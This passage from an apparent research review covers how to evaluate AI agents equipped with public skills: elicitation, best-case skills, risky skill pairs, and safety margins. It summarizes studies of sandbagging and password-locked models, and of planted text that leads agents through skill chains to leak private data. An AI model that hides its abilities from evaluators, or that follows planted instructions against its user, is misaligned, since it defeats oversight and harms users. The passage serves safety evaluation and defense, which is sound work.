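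That estimate is too low whenever several of the options would have worked. If half of them were good enough at each point, the agent's chance of succeeding without help would be 1 in 8. Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that it underestimated the true success rate on every task. An inability argument is most vulnerable to underestimates. Shah and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, described their approach to capability evaluations in 2025 and cited the 2024 paper for a different technique, *milestones*, which give an agent credit for partial progress.

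Expert bits are also a poor measure of the help a skill gives. In the original method, an expert had to be present at every run, but a skill's author supplies the help once and anyone can download it. Eight bits fit in a single character of a file, so one line of a public skill may be enough for an agent that is eight bits short of a dangerous task to complete it.

Security evaluations often use hints or subtasks for a similar purpose. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, breaks each task into smaller questions that lead toward the flag, and evaluators can run an agent with or without them. Comparing the two runs shows which step the agent fails. But whoever wrote the questions knew the solution, so giving them to an agent is more like giving it part of the answer key than giving it a skill. Evaluators can use subtasks to find the hard step, then have an expert write a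 general skill for that step and test the skill on other tasks.

### Stand-in tasks

By the earlier calculation for failed runs, an agent that fails all 20 held-out tasks with the best-case skill loaded could still solve about 14% of all such tasks. With 60 tasks, it could still solve about 5%. The calculation assumes that the evaluators drew the tasks at random from the harmful ones, which they can rarely do.

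Shah and colleagues explain that a threshold such as meaningful help for an amateur making a bioweapon is abstract, and that turning it into tasks takes a great deal of work on how such an attack would go. Ethics and cost also prevent evaluators from running the whole attack, so they may have to substitute a written test on how to synthesize a pathogen. A skill that doesn't raise the score on that test might still help somebody in a laboratory, and more held-out questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal that.

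### Is the model trying?

A skill can't reveal an ability that the model holds back. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an article from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists several reasons a model might underperform in a test. It might avoid harmful tasks, or imitate what a human would do even when it has a better method. It might also underperform deliberately to look safe, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request.

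An agent may also give up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of agents that try to exploit software vulnerabilities, uses a model to label 1,097 of the agents' progress summaries by whether the agent declares some goal impossible. The labeling instructions distinguish this from whether the goal really is impossible. Evaluators should make the same distinction when they read failed runs. The best-case skill can tell the agent to keep going and list other approaches to try.

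Researchers have also tested whether evaluators can recover abilities that a model deliberately hides. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and reinforcement learning, which needs only scores, also often worked. They warn that recovery may be unreliable when nobody can produce good demonstrations, for example because the hidden ability exceeds what people can do.

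Redwood Research points out that researchers trained all these models to underperform, and that a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently to fine-tuning. It adds that this kind of experiment can only check for abilities that somebody has already seen the model display.

The method that worked was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, whereas a skill does not. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging would have to fine-tune the model first and then give it the best-case skill. That conflicts with keeping tasks held out. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing, where the model sandbags on only one. If that task is in the test half, training doesn't address the sandbagging, and the low score looks like inability.

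To get an upper bound, evaluators should also have the harness insert the skill's text, as in the registry search, so that a model's failure to open the skill doesn't lower the score.

### Who the expert stands in for

Redwood Research's general logic is that a developer can't test every person who might misuse its system, so it replaces them with a *bounding adversary* that is at least as dangerous. In the article's example, a red team (people the developer pays to attack its own system) of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team likely outnumbers all such attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Whether the bound holds then depends on how the two groups compare in labor and skill.

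Public skills make the comparison harder because a lone attacker who installs one borrows its author's work, so the red team has to match the best author in the registry as well as the attacker. Redwood Research partly anticipates this, arguing that the red team can also use anything the wider community has published and so stays ahead of an attacker who relies on the same material. This works for skills published before the test. For later ones, Redwood concedes that a developer probably can't produce a bounding adversary for the entire machine learning research community, and the same surely goes for everyone who might publish a skill.

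For settings that keep changing, it proposes forecasting improvements, or approximating the setting by a series of fixed ones and rerunning the evaluation as conditions change. If a rerun shows a dangerous improvement, a developer that still keeps the model on its own secure servers can respond, but one that has released the weights can't withdraw the model. The section on how long an assessment lasts discusses the margin that the best-case score needs between reruns.

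Later techniques can greatly improve a model's results. Shah and colleagues cite work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve a model's results on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, by up to 20 times. They conclude that evaluators will always be able to improve a model's performance further, so there is no clear point at which to stop. They think that requiring evaluators to put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

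Evaluators who aim only to put in more effort than the attacker will probably do too little, because the attacker can also use, for free, the work of thousands of skill authors, most of whom mean no harm. Public skills therefore weaken the case against requiring evaluators to exceed the attacker's effort by a wide margin. Such a margin may be wasteful when the attacker acts alone, since one attacker can put in only so much effort.

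Shah and colleagues also suggest giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for attackers who try harder. Someone writing a best-case skill could be given logs of the agent's failed runs, hundreds of practice attempts and a model that doesn't refuse. These help an author find out what the agent lacks. They might have helped the cookbook expert notice the misread quantities and add a table of weights, though nothing guarantees it.

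### The bound that results

Let A(h) be all the skills that a certain kind of author could write in h hours under the test rules. The score with the best-case skill estimates the maximum of C over A(h). It is a ceiling for skills by comparable authors with comparable budgets, to the extent that the evaluators' authors came close to that maximum. To use it as a ceiling on C* as well, the evaluator needs a separate argument that no set of public skills will do better than the best skill in A(h), and no test can show this for skills that don't exist yet.

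An evaluator could defend the claim that four specialists with 80 hours each, and an automated skill writer with a stated number of attempts, could not get a helpful-only version of the agent above 45 on 60 held-out tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". For a best-case skill, those details include who wrote it, how long they worked, how many versions they tried and what they could see. If the writers worked separately, their individual scores matter too, because four scores between 43 and 45 are better evidence of a ceiling than one at 45 and three near 20.

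The evaluator can easily check the part of the claim that covers existing skills by running the strongest sets from the registry search on the same held-out tasks. If any of them reliably beats the experts' best-case skill, that skill's score is not an upper bound.

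## Can harmless skills combine into a dangerous capability?

A best-case skill puts an expert's knowledge into one folder, but a user of a public registry may combine several folders written by people who have never met. In the cookbook example, *kitchen-units* adds 25 points, but only when combined with *card-reader*. Safety researchers worry about sets in which every skill looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous. They often call this danger "emergent", but the word covers two things that evaluators have to test in different ways.

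*Combined access* means several skills together let an agent reach something that none of them reaches alone. If one skill reads files on the user's machine and another sends data over the network, an agent with both can send private files to a stranger. *Combined competence* means several skills together supply the know-how for a task that the agent can't finish with any one of them. An evaluator can estimate combined access by reading the skills' files, since it depends on permissions and connections. Combined competence depends on what the model does with the instructions, so only test runs can measure it. Most published measurements concern access.

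### Why checking the parts isn't enough

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an agent's abilities as a list of items joined by rules. A rule applies only when the agent has everything the rule requires. In Spera's example of booking a trip, the agent can book the flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. Mathematicians call this structure a *directed hypergraph*. The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If F is a set of forbidden items, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F.

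In this model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, because taking items away can't make a new rule apply. But two safe sets can form an unsafe one. The proof needs only three items and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden item f:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is not

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades and claims only to have formalized it for AI agents. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They treat a skill as a set of possible actions and consider every sequence that an agent could build from them. An agent with two skills can carry out every sequence available with either skill alone, so if the pair is safe, each skill is too. But two skills that are safe separately can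 be unsafe together, because the pair also allows sequences that mix actions from both.

Both arguments assume that adding a skill never reduces what an agent can do. This holds for permissions, so an evaluator who gives an agent every kind of access at once and finds nothing dangerous within reach has also ruled out danger from every smaller set of permissions. But adding a skill can lower an agent's score. The cookbook agent scores 70 with four skills and 90 without *house-style*, so if the danger threshold were 80, it would pass with all four skills and fail with *house-style* removed.

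Spera also argues that adding items brings diminishing returns, which would give a greedy search its 63% guarantee. The three-item example contradicts this, because adding u₂ to an empty set gains one item, while adding it to u₁ gains two (u₂ and f). A greedy search for dangerous access can therefore miss a pair, just as a greedy search for high scores can.

Computing the closure of one set of skills, meaning everything those skills make possible together, is fast when the rules for combining them are known. People can write down most of these rules for file and network access, but nobody has such a list for what a language model can do after reading two documents.

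### Counting risky pairs in a registry

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, used a framework called SkillReact to count pairs of skills on ClawHub whose combined access is risky. Their crawler found 5,128 skills, and they were able to download 1,520. A script then searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight kinds of access, such as reading files, sending data over the network, starting programs and using stored credentials. The researchers had also listed ten forbidden combinations of access, such as file reading with outgoing network access, which counts as possible data theft.

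The script flagged 869 of the 1,520 skills because each had a forbidden combination of access by itself. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. When the researchers pooled the access of both skills in each pair and checked again, 47,075 pairs (22.25%) had a forbidden combination.

Wang and colleagues treat 22.25% as an upper bound, mainly because they designed the script to miss as little as possible. A web address in a skill's files is enough for the network label, and a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can trigger the credentials label. On a sample of 50 skills, the script's labels agreed only slightly with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (an average κ of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A flagged pair also has only the capabilities needed for harm. The count assumes that the harness lets all skills share everything, and it doesn't show that any agent would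 combine the two skills.

The figure is an upper bound only for pairs of skills that each passed alone, and only for the ten listed combinations. It excludes sets of three skills and the 869 skills that failed alone, which someone misusing an agent can install just as easily.

The researchers audited a sample to estimate how many flags were real. A pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. The researchers drew 20 hits at random for each combination, 200 in total. Two language models judged each hit, and then a person reviewed all 200, checking whether both skills really had the access and whether the harm was plausible. Weighted by how common each combination is, the person upheld 18.2% of hits (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That implies about 14,400 real hits in the registry snapshot. Every risky pair has at least one real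 hit, so this estimate implies that at most about 6.8% of all skill pairs are risky.

The 18.2% figure depends heavily on a few judgments. Data theft makes up 43% of the weight, and the auditor upheld 2 of the 20 data theft hits. Upholding two more would have raised the overall figure to about 22.5%. The auditor also saw the two models' verdicts before deciding, and agreed with the models in all 159 cases where both gave the same verdict. The paper acknowledges that seeing the verdicts may have biased the result and that there was no second auditor.

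### Does the pair make the difference?

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on flagged pairs. They gave each model the text of two skills whose combined access would let it download and run a program, and asked it directly to do so. On three such pairs, with three runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence of commands in all nine runs. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight runs and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Six models from other developers got the same request without any tools, so the researchers could judge only their written replies. Three complied in all nine runs, and the most cautious complied fully in one.

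A control with those six models kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills:

| Skills installed | Runs in which the model complied |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the flagged pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and it was no higher with the flagged pair than with an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether a model complies depends on the request and the model's disposition. The control is small and measures willingness, since none of these models could run a command. The researchers didn't repeat it with the Claude models, and they warn that Haiku might behave differently.

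The control is consistent with the user having asked for something that an agent with a shell and an internet connection can already do without skills. Such an agent can read files, send data and start programs, so installing a file-reading skill and a network skill gives it little or no new access. The 14,400 hits would matter most for an agent with no access of its own, and they are weak evidence about the capability of the coding agents that people mostly use with skills.

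A pair of skills can still give an agent access that a shell does not. A skill may come with a connection to a paid service, control a device, or run in a harness that blocks the shell but permits approved skills. An evaluator can list what the agent can access without skills and count only the pairs that add to it. In most coding harnesses, this method should count far fewer than 22% of pairs.

### When someone else exploits the pair

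Combined access matters more when an outsider wants to turn the agent against its user. The request then doesn't come from the user, and a skill that suggests a convenient next step may change what the agent does without being asked. This concerns the agent's propensities more than its capabilities, but most of the experimental evidence is about it.

Zhou and colleagues collected 4,000 public skills and chose eight harmful behaviors, such as stealing credentials. For each behavior, they split the requirements into two halves, searched for skills that covered each half, and selected 70 pairs, for a total of 560 across the eight behaviors. About 98% of the selected skills passed each of three security scanners. They ran the pairs in a sandbox and counted a success only if the harmful change happened there.

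When the prompt described only an innocent task, 17.0% of the chosen pairs produced the harmful behavior, compared with 3.1% of random pairs and 7.1% of pairs selected for their similarity to the target. After the researchers revised both skills in response to failed runs, the success rate rose to 52.3% for the chosen pairs but only to 4.5% for random pairs. Revision can improve how two skills work together but can't add a function that both lack.

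Success also depended heavily on the prompt and the model. When the prompt included information that helped connect the two skills, the unrevised pairs succeeded in 27.9% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. The main comparisons all have two skills installed, so they show which pairs work best but not how much the agent could do with one skill or none.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, searched for chains in 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labeled clean. Their program, KnotScryer, draws a link between two skills only under four conditions:

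- the output of one is a type of data that the other accepts
- the agent can see that output
- the agent can supply the other skill's input
- the skills' files contain evidence for the agent seeing the output and supplying the input

It then looks for paths along which private data or untrusted content reaches a forbidden operation, and it found 612 of them. The researchers planted text in a source that the first skill in a chain reads, gave the agent an ordinary task, and checked whether it completed the chain. On average across three harnesses and three models, 79.2% of the chains worked. They ran each chain at most twice per combination of harness and model, and counted it as working if either run succeeded.

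Simpler matching did much worse. Among 1,062 popular skills, linking skills by risk labels gave 829,462 pairings. In a random sample of 500, 16.5% succeeded with the model GLM-5.1, compared with 85.6% of KnotScryer's chains. Linking by data type alone did little better, at 18.2%. The comparison is imperfect because most of KnotScryer's 612 chains come from the full collection, not from the popular skills. Still, it supports the view that a check like SkillReact's, which only combines the access of two skills, flags many pairs that an agent would never connect.

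"Clean" here means only that ClawHub had cleared the skill. Li and colleagues also checked the chains against a second scanner's labels. Of the 612 chains, 522 contained at least one skill labeled unsafe, and only 84 consisted entirely of skills labeled safe.

They also ran one control, in which an agent with both skills installed sent private information to an outsider but refused when one of the skills was removed. This result and SkillReact's aren't directly comparable because the two controls tested different situations. In SkillReact's control, the user made the harmful request, and the skills didn't increase compliance. In the outsider's attack, the planted text named the second skill, so removing it left the agent with an instruction it couldn't follow as written. An assessment of misuse is closer to SkillReact's control.

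*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, which compares single skills with pairs to test whether harmless skills can cause harm together. In one part, the first skill finds a target and the second can act on it. Agents caused harm in almost no runs with a single skill and in 33.6% with both. In another part, advice from one skill influences a later approval decision, and the share of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. The skills and environment were artificial, which makes the comparison clean but shows little about how often real skills combine this way.

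### Measuring combined competence

For competence, the evaluator needs four scores. For skills A and B, the *interaction term* is

I(A, B) = C(A and B) − C(A) − C(B) + C(none)

If the skills had no effect on each other, the score with both would be the score with none plus each skill's separate gain. The interaction term is the real score minus that prediction. For card-reader and kitchen-units it is 55 − 30 − 10 + 10 = 25. For card-reader and *book-layout* it is 40 − 30 − 15 + 10 = 5. Two skills that teach the same thing have a negative interaction. If each of two transcription scripts raised the score from 10 to 30, and both together also gave 30, the term would be 30 − 30 − 30 + 10 = −20.

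A pair of skills can have a positive interaction term without being dangerous. In the SkillReact control, the flagged pair has an interaction of 11 − 12 − 11 + 17 = 5 runs out of 18, or 28 percentage points, although models complied less with the pair than with no skills. Each skill alone lowered compliance, and the second lowered it less when the first was already installed. For a release decision, the evaluator has to compare C(A and B) with the threshold. The interaction term shows whether tests of single skills would have predicted that score.

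Two skills can have a large interaction even if neither changes the other's effect. Suppose a task requires two independent steps, and the agent completes each 20% of the time. Skill A raises the first step's success rate to 80%, and skill B does the same for the second. The agent then completes the task in 4% of runs with no skills, 16% with either one and 64% with both. Each skill quadruples the task's success rate whether or not the other is present. An evaluator who tested the skills separately and added the two 12-point gains to the baseline would predict 28% with both, so the interaction is 64 − 28 = 36 points.

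Interactions are also expensive to measure, because each of the four scores has its own error. If the pass rate is 10% with no skills, 20% with either skill alone and 45% with both, the interaction is 15 points. Detecting it would take about 230 runs per condition, or 920 in total, by the same approximation as for a simple ablation. On a shortlist of 50 skills, the evaluator can reuse the scores for single skills and for no skills, but testing all 1,225 pairs would still take about 293,000 runs, or roughly $91,000 at 31 cents each.

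Longer context can also distort the result, because an agent with two skills has more text to read. *SkillCenter* (2026) controls for this in ordinary ablations by comparing retrieved skills with three irrelevant ones of similar length, and finds that skills picked by keyword search never beat the irrelevant ones. An evaluator could fill the empty places in the four conditions with irrelevant skills of similar length.

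### What the evidence shows so far

There is little direct evidence of what agents can do by combining skills. Measuring this would require a benchmark whose tasks need several skills and which scores the agent with no skills, with each skill alone and with the whole set. The closest studies each lack at least one of these features.

*Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026) uses 20 tasks, each of which comes with two to four skills and ends in a document, image, video or similar file. These tasks suit the question, but the study compares ways of coordinating skills, so every condition in its controlled experiment includes all of a task's skills. A model also judges the finished files in pairs, which produces preferences instead of the pass rates needed to estimate an interaction term. Running the same tasks with one skill at a time and a fixed scoring rule would provide much of the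 missing evidence.

*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures interactions inside a single skill. It splits the skill into units, such as rules, examples and scripts, and uses the *Shapley value* to give each unit a share of the credit for the score. The method adds the units one at a time, in many orders, and averages the gain from each. With two units, each one's value is its gain alone plus half the interaction. If whole skills were the units, card-reader's value would be 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 points and kitchen-units' would be 0 + 12.5 = 12.5, which add up to the pair's full gain of 45.

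Removing one unit at a time takes far fewer runs than the Shapley method but gives a misleading answer. The pair loses 45 points without card-reader and 25 without kitchen-units, a total of 70, which is more than the pair gained. Li and colleagues calculate that a full Shapley study of a skill with 50 units would take 40,800 runs, and they cut this more than tenfold by using a few tasks per order and stopping once the score matches that of the full skill. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies a similar method to the steps of SkillsBench skills. An evaluator could use either method on a set of separate skills, but both are designed to divide credit fairly, and a release decision needs only the score of the best set.

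The results for whole skills mostly suggest instead that skills interfere with each other. When Gong and colleagues searched for better sets of skills for software tasks, adding a skill never raised the pass rate. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested seven models with two skills for the same job. The models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was alone, but only 61% or 62% when both skills were present. Usually they followed all the rules unique to one skill and none of those unique to the other.

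This kind of clash is weak evidence that a combination is harmless, because a user can repair it. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 merged both skills into one file, and all seven models then followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be satisfied together. A low score from two clashing skills installed side by side therefore understates what a determined user could achieve with them.

In the refinement experiments by Liu and colleagues, Claude passed a neural-network task only after combining methods from two skills. This is the clearest case of two skills complementing each other, but it is a single task, and the practice attempt may also have helped.

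Whether harmless skills combine into a dangerous capability probably depends on what the model already knows. *SkillCenter* reports that even the right skill was decisive only where the model lacked the knowledge. If a dangerous task needs two procedures and the model already knows one, it needs only the skill for the other, and testing that skill alone will reveal the danger. The model needs both skills only when it knows neither procedure. The pairs that matter may therefore change from one model to the next, and a stronger model may need only one skill for a task that took its predecessor two.

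### Looking for the missing steps

Testing all pairs is impractical, but the method Zhou and colleagues used suggests a way to narrow the search. They chose pairs of skills that covered complementary halves of a task, and these succeeded more than five times as often as random pairs. An evaluator can similarly divide a dangerous task into steps, find the ones where the agent fails, and shortlist skills for each. With three failing steps and five candidates for each, there are 125 sets to try, compared with 1.3 million sets of three from a general shortlist of 200 skills.

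This also catches pairs that a greedy search misses because neither skill helps alone. But a failure early in the task can hide later ones. A tester watching the cookbook agent misread every card wouldn't learn that it also converts cups to grams badly, and so wouldn't look for kitchen-units. Testers can avoid this by giving the agent a correct result for each earlier step and testing the next one separately. If they give the cookbook agent accurate transcriptions, its bad conversions show up before anyone has installed a card-reading skill.

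## How long does an assessment last, and how much margin should it carry?

A search for missing steps covers only skills that are already published. As authors publish more, the highest score a user can reach may rise. A developer who wants to rely on a test for several months therefore needs a *margin* between the measured score and the threshold. The right width depends on how quickly newly published skills raise the score. Researchers have mostly counted skills, which is a poor substitute for measuring that rate.

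### Which counts are comparable

Three skill counts from 2026 seem to show growth. In January, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries. *MalSkills* covers 150,108 skills from seven registries, with registry totals as of March. Li and colleagues, who built SkillsBench, counted 2,014,000 entries around the end of April.

The second count is higher than the first because it includes five more registries. In January, Liu and colleagues took 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from SkillsMP, a site that indexes skill files on GitHub. *MalSkills* took 9,643 and 11,064 from the same two sites, 79% fewer in total, although SkillsMP listed more than 546,000 skills by then. Adding registries raises a count quickly because registries share few skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that only 6.3% of software-engineering skills appeared in more than one of four marketplaces.

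The SkillsBench total combines 234,896 entries found directly on GitHub, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill that is both on GitHub and in a marketplace can count twice. Their January snapshot held 37,000 skills. The more than fifty-fold increase since then reflects both new skills and a wider search, because Liu and colleagues had already found 98,380 skills on two sites in January.

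Measuring growth requires counting the same registry in the same way more than once. In *After the Party* (2026), Xiong and Zhang crawled all of ClawHub on June 22 and July 14 and reconstructed its March 20 contents from an archive and the listings' creation dates. The table lists their figures with the crawl in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* and three counts of SkillsMP, the last from *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026).

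| Registry | Date in 2026 | Skills | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | March 18 | 26,502 | crawl |
| ClawHub | March 20 | 33,399 | reconstruction |
| ClawHub | June 22 | 65,175 | crawl |
| ClawHub | July 14 | 68,096 | crawl |
| SkillsMP | January | 73,193 | crawl through the site's search |
| SkillsMP | March | over 546,000 | site's own total |
| SkillsMP | June 6 | 1,640,440 | site's own total |

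The two March counts of ClawHub are two days apart and differ by 26%, so a difference of that size between studies may reflect only their methods. Xiong and Zhang's own series is a safer measure of growth. It shows ClawHub growing by 95% in the 91 days to June 22, then by 4.5% in the next 22 days. At the first rate ClawHub would double in about three months, and at the second in almost a year. SkillsMP tripled between March and June, but it lists whatever skill files it finds on GitHub, so some of that growth may come from better coverage.

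Net totals don't show how many listings come and go. About 2,400 of the March listings had gone by June, and another 1,601 disappeared by July 14, while 4,522 new ones appeared after June's count. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* charts weekly running totals of creations, updates and installs on ClawHub, and puts installs above 150,000 within three months. Xiong and Zhang's monthly figures work out to about 5,900 new listings a week in March and 3,500 in April, counting only those still visible in June. From June 22 to July 14, about 1,400 new listings appeared each week.

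An update can also turn a useless skill into a useful one without increasing the number of skills. By June, 41% of ClawHub listings had more than one version.

### Why the count is a weak proxy for capability

The best score an agent can reach depends on a few good skills, so duplicates and broken files add nothing to it. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.68 million skills and kept just over 290,000 for its category statistics after checking formats, merging duplicates and profiling the rest. The name "skill-creator" alone occurred more than 5,000 times. *SkillReason* (2026) discarded 7,910 of 69,138 skills for faults such as missing names, placeholder text or unreadable files.

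Estimates of duplication vary widely. *Skills Are Not Islands* found that only 0.52% of 1.43 million SkillsMP records were exact copies by hash, but hash matching misses copies that differ by even one character.

The count of new skills still gives a rough estimate of the chance that the best skill for a task is a new one, if we assume that every skill in a registry is equally likely to be the best. Of the 65,175 ClawHub listings visible in June, 34,144 had appeared after March 20, which gives a 52% chance that the best skill was among them. For the 22 days to July 14, the chance is about 7%. These estimates don't measure how much better the new skill is, and they are too high if later skills are more often copies of earlier ones.

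Growth in the pool of skills can even lower an ordinary user's score, because a larger pool is harder to search. In a routing test by Liu and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to list ten skills for each query. Its list included every skill the query needed 90.7% of the time with 1,000 skills to choose from, and 62.7% with 79,141. So a score measured in realistic conditions may stay flat even when the pool has gained better skills that a determined user would find.

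### Early attempts to size the margin

Work on margins began before public skills existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as giving it tools or better prompts. Because the techniques had been tested on different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computation spent on training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

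1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and math, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks is therefore more than 20.

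Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use one of them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. They suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one developers currently consider hazardous.

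To convert a compute-equivalent gain into a margin in points, an evaluator has to know how the score rises with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the compute adds 20 points to a test of dangerous capability. A fivefold gain is then worth 20 × log₁₀ 5 = 14 points, and a twentyfold gain is worth 26. The conversion assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and it applies only to tasks that the technique helps with. Davidson and colleagues leave open how large the gain is when several techniques are combined. Many of the techniques they studied, including tool use and step-by-step reasoning, are now standard in agents, so the score on release day already includes their gains.

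METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes a safety margin in its example protocol for evaluators. The margin covers improvements that a developer makes before the next evaluation, or that outsiders make, particularly if they steal the model's weights. To estimate roughly how large this margin should be, METR tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in 2024 on 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, system administration, research and reasoning.

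With a simple harness, the original GPT-4 base model scored 5%, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 points before rounding, about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its best harness.

METR then kept the June 2023 model fixed and improved the harness, adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. It also added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a well-trained agent much more capable.

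The measured gain closest to what users can add after release is 8 points, but a cautious margin would be larger. The gain is the difference between two scores, each with a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. If their errors were independent, the true gain could be as high as 16 or 17 points. METR adds that its estimate could be too low because it was able to fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's interface, left obvious techniques untried, and used tasks that were not mainly about dangerous capabilities. It also picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between its agents, which could make the estimate too high.

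### What the same model gains today

Later studies have measured the same kind of gain on newer agents. Wei and colleagues gave their imagined adversary a small budget, which added more than 20 points without any new skills.

The SkillsVote experiments come closest to answering this question because they kept the model and harness fixed while adding a skill library. Liu and colleagues ran three OpenAI models in Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times per task. They tested one library built from agents' earlier work on 48 tasks from a related benchmark, and another of about 10,000 public skills that had passed quality checks and came from GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars. Before each task, a separate agent searched the library and picked a few skills.

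| Model | No skills (%) | Skills from earlier tasks (%) | Public skills (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 78.1 |

The library built from 48 tasks beat the 10,000 public skills for every model, which is another reason not to judge a library by its size. Some changes on the 30 hard tasks were larger than the average changes. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 30.0% to 43.3% with skills from earlier tasks, while GPT-5.5 fell from 72.1% to 62.1% with public skills. The GPT-5.5 figures leave out four tasks, including password recovery, because OpenAI's cyber-risk review blocked them. Those four are closer to what a dangerous-capability test covers than most of the remaining tasks.

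A much larger gain can mean that the baseline was incomplete. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in simulated online services, skills and an added prompt raised the models' scores from 0–8% to 39–63%. Without them, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps, and the paper calls this baseline an "information floor". A developer who tested such an agent with no skills would need a margin of up to 60 points to cover instructions that any user would have.

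Gains also come from the harness and from newer models. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an ablation in which long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and other supporting code 2.2, while changing the system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses that improved weaker models without changing their weights. An unchanged model's best score can therefore rise when somebody releases a better model, because the better model can write the old model's harness and possibly its skills.

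These studies compare two setups at about the same time, so they measure the gain from each package of help but not the gain per month. They suggest that a margin of 5 to 10 points is plausible for a well-equipped general agent but too small for a poorly equipped one or for a determined attacker with feedback.

### From margin to expiry date

If the gain per month were known, an evaluator could calculate how long a result lasts. Let m be the margin, which is the threshold minus the measured score, and let r be the number of points that outside additions add each month. The result expires after

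T = m / r

months. The same relation gives the margin for a fixed schedule. A developer who plans to test again after T months needs m to be at least r × T.

For illustration, if the threshold is 60 and the measured score is 42, the margin m is 18 points. The result then lasts six months if r is 3 points a month, and three months if r is 6.

Measurement error shortens the time a result lasts. If the 42% score comes from 100 independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 50%. Using that limit reduces the margin to 10 points, so the result lasts a little over three months at r = 3. If a new test takes a month, it has to start soon after the second month. The score in the formula should also come from the strongest available test, usually the registry search or the best-case skill, whichever scores higher, because a weak test makes the margin look wider than it is.

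The monthly rate, r, is harder to get. An evaluator with dated snapshots can estimate it before release by running the new agent against one from three months ago and one from today, then dividing the difference in scores by three. But with 100 runs on each snapshot and a score near 42%, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, or 2.3 points a month. If the estimate is r = 3, the true rate could plausibly be anything from a slight decline to more than 7 points a month. At the top of that range, a margin of 18 points lasts ten weeks. Using the same tasks on both snapshots reduces the error, and more runs reduce it further.

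The past rate may also not predict the future rate. ClawHub's listings grew far more slowly after June than before, so a rate measured in spring could be too high by autumn, or too low if a new model makes good skills easier to write.

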